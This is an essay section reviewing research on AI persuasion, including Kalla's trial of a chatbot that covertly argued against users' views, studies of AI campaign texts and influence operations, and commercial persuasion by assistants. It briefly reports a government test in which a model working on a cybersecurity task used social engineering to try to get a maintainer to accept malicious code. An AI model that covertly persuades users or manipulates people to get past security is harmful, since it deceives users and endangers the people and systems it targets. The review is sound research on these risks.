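In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Alexander Coppock argues against the explanation that voters are too partisan to respond to evidence. He draws on many experiments that gave people information about political issues. People on opposite sides generally moved towards the position the information supported, by similar small amounts. He did not find the backlash that one might expect from Taber and Lodge's experiments, in which people became more extreme after reading arguments on both sides.

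Two people can both respond correctly to evidence and still disagree. In a made-up example, one is 20% confident that a policy works and the other is 80% confident. Both read a study with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in the policy's favour. If they update correctly, the sceptic moves to 27% and the supporter to 86%, which narrows the gap between them only from 60 points to 58. An observer who looked only at the gap might wrongly conclude that both had ignored the study.

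Coppock's experiments measured people who had received the information, but a campaign first has to get it to them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, separates receiving a message from accepting it, and persuasion requires both. Near an election, voters may also have already heard a campaign's best points, and evidence they have already taken into account should not move them again. Any effect then has to last until they vote. In the British experiments with 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

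People can be quite responsive to arguments and yet hardly ever change their minds about politics. This fits Mercier's view, from the 80,000 Hours interview, that people mostly ignore persuaders they can't question. But ignoring persuaders doesn't protect people in the same way as good judgement, because a voter who throws away a leaflet unread misses any sound arguments in it as well as any misleading ones.

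### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly

A chatbot might avoid the problem of getting people's attention, because its users come to it. To test this, Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group had a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade them. The second group had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

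| What participants had | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change on a two-choice policy question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The single conversation had more than ten times the effect of the eight weeks. Kalla argues this is because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation, as an experimenter in effect can. He concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies.

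The third group shows that people in the study could change their minds about the policy, so the weak result in the first group can't be due to people's views being fixed or the issue being badly chosen.

The effect could be small because some participants never raised the topic. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails and plan meals may never mention economic policy, but is still included in the average. If covert persuasion worked as well as the open conversation on everyone who raised the topic, and had no effect on the rest, an average of 0.034 would mean that about 9% of people had raised it. If only 40% of the effect remained by the final survey, the share would be about 24%. If half the participants had raised the topic, the average effect on them would be only 0.068, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

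An operator could make up for a shortage of opportunities by having the chatbot bring up the subject itself, though users might find that suspicious or annoying. Making covert arguments more powerful would be harder, because a chatbot that has to hide its attempt to persuade can't fill a conversation with facts about the minimum wage when the user has asked for help with a budget. In the earlier trials, models were more persuasive when they made more claims, so hiding the attempt probably meant giving up much of what makes AI persuasive.

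With equal groups of about 1,050 people, chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations between two groups, or somewhat less if the analysis adjusted for people's starting opinions. The covert chatbot may therefore have had no effect. But a trial of this size can rule out an effect much above 0.12 standard deviations, which is a third of the effect of one open conversation.

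An effect of one percentage point could still matter if it were real and many people used the same assistant. If 40% of voters used it and it moved them by one point, the whole electorate would move by 0.4 points, enough to decide only a very close referendum. The actual shift may be smaller, because Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought, while many users would already agree with an operator promoting one side.

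The trial also can't rule out larger effects over several years, or on subjects that people ask chatbots about more often and have weaker opinions on. Someone unsure which pension to choose, for example, will raise the topic on their own and may have no view to defend.

### The dispute over missing campaigns

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) looked for the effects on elections that one might expect if AI models can out-argue champion debaters, and found none. He points out that campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost badly. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races Democrats beat the polls by about four points.

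This is weak evidence about the kind of persuasion that the trials measured. An advertisement can't answer a viewer's objections, whoever or whatever made it, so the trials give little reason to expect a cheaply generated advertisement to outperform an ordinary one. Many other things also affect elections and polling errors. Republicans might have lost by slightly more without the advertisements, and an effect of half a point would be undetectable given a polling error of four points.

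Tadepalli's evidence from text messages is more relevant. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that used chatbots to hold typed conversations with voters. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used these chatbots despite being "personally pretty against AI". Campaigns load the chatbots with approved material. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds.

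According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that between 10% and 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters, that is 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long exchanges. If everyone who replied was as easy to persuade as the people in Kalla's open conversations, support for a policy would rise by 21 percentage points among them, but by less than 0.4 points among all 100,000. A campaign can therefore have very disappointing results even if its chatbot is very persuasive, because so few voters reply.

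Tadepalli also cites covert influence operations run from Russia, China and Iran. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But the report dates from 2024, when models were much weaker. OpenAI can also report only the operations it has detected, and a successful one would presumably try hard to avoid detection.

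He calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention and trust the AI by default. He adds that people willing to take part probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. The first point is convincing, but the second fits less well with the conversations about conspiracy theories, which shifted the views of even confident believers.

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, reached a similar view. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The arguments themselves cost almost nothing, so most of that money goes on reaching people. Switching a campaign entirely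 to AI would be useful but not transformative, since at those prices it could persuade between a third more people and twice as many for the same budget.

Simon expects the same obstacles to limit persuasion "for good and ill". For example, a chatbot that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory is of little use if believers never open it.

Some of those who worry most about AI persuasion agree that it has not yet had large effects. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a piece for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) concludes that AI systems probably do not beat professionals outside the laboratory. But Linch's definition of persuasion goes well beyond winning a typed argument, and includes capturing attention, building relationships and deceiving people. The trials provide little evidence about these abilities, because in most of them someone else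 had already got people to listen. In a later essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI could soon exceed the best human persuaders. The lack of visible campaigns in 2026 doesn't refute this prediction about later systems, but it does suggest that skill in debate won't be enough to produce large effects.

Looking for swings in public opinion would also miss persuasion aimed at a few people. A 1.7% reply rate is a failure for a campaign but may give a fraudster enough victims. In *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute lists reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, and of extremists using it to recruit. In one of the institute's own tests, a model working on a cybersecurity problem used social engineering (manipulating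 people to get past security) to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The institute notes that such examples don't show how effective AI influence is.

### Influence through assistants people already consult

Tadepalli and Simon focus mostly on persuaders who have to find an audience, but an AI assistant that people consult every day already has one. Its users want the answers to their questions, and they may have learned to trust it because it was right about other things. They may also argue with it less than they would with a person. Tomaino began his research by asking whether AI's biases could eventually become our own, which could happen without anyone running a campaign.

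*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) acknowledges a fierce debate over whether misinformation changes political attitudes, but cites long-term studies that found media influence. One of them, by Florian Foos and Daniel Bischof, used a boycott of *The Sun* on Merseyside that followed the paper's false reporting of the 1989 Hillsborough football disaster. *The Sun* was hostile to the European Union, and after people stopped buying it, hostility to the EU fell on Merseyside compared with other areas. The boycott was not randomly assigned, so something else about Merseyside may explain part of the difference. Many readers probably bought the paper for its football or gossip and for years came across its views on Europe along the way, much as a user might come across an AI assistant's views while asking about something else.

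Kalla's trial is the most direct test of this idea so far, and its result counts against a large effect on political views within two months. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found that models persuaded people when told to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect on people's views when giving information without such instructions. The null result excluded even the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would be of interest. This suggests that an assistant's unintended political leanings are less of a concern than an operator who deliberately uses an assistant to persuade.

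Assistants may have the least influence in politics, however, because people have opinions to defend and hear the other side elsewhere. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) instead studied shoppers picking an e-book from a large catalogue. They note that companies have growing economic incentives to build commercial influence into conversations with AI. Someone who asks an assistant for a book wants a recommendation and has no position to defend, so has little reason to look for objections. The shopper also doesn't know which books the assistant left out.

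Influence of this kind would be hard to detect from outside because an assistant gives each user a different answer in private, whereas anyone could buy a copy of *The Sun* and read its coverage of Europe. Kalla could measure his chatbot's effect only because he had decided what it would argue and who would use it.
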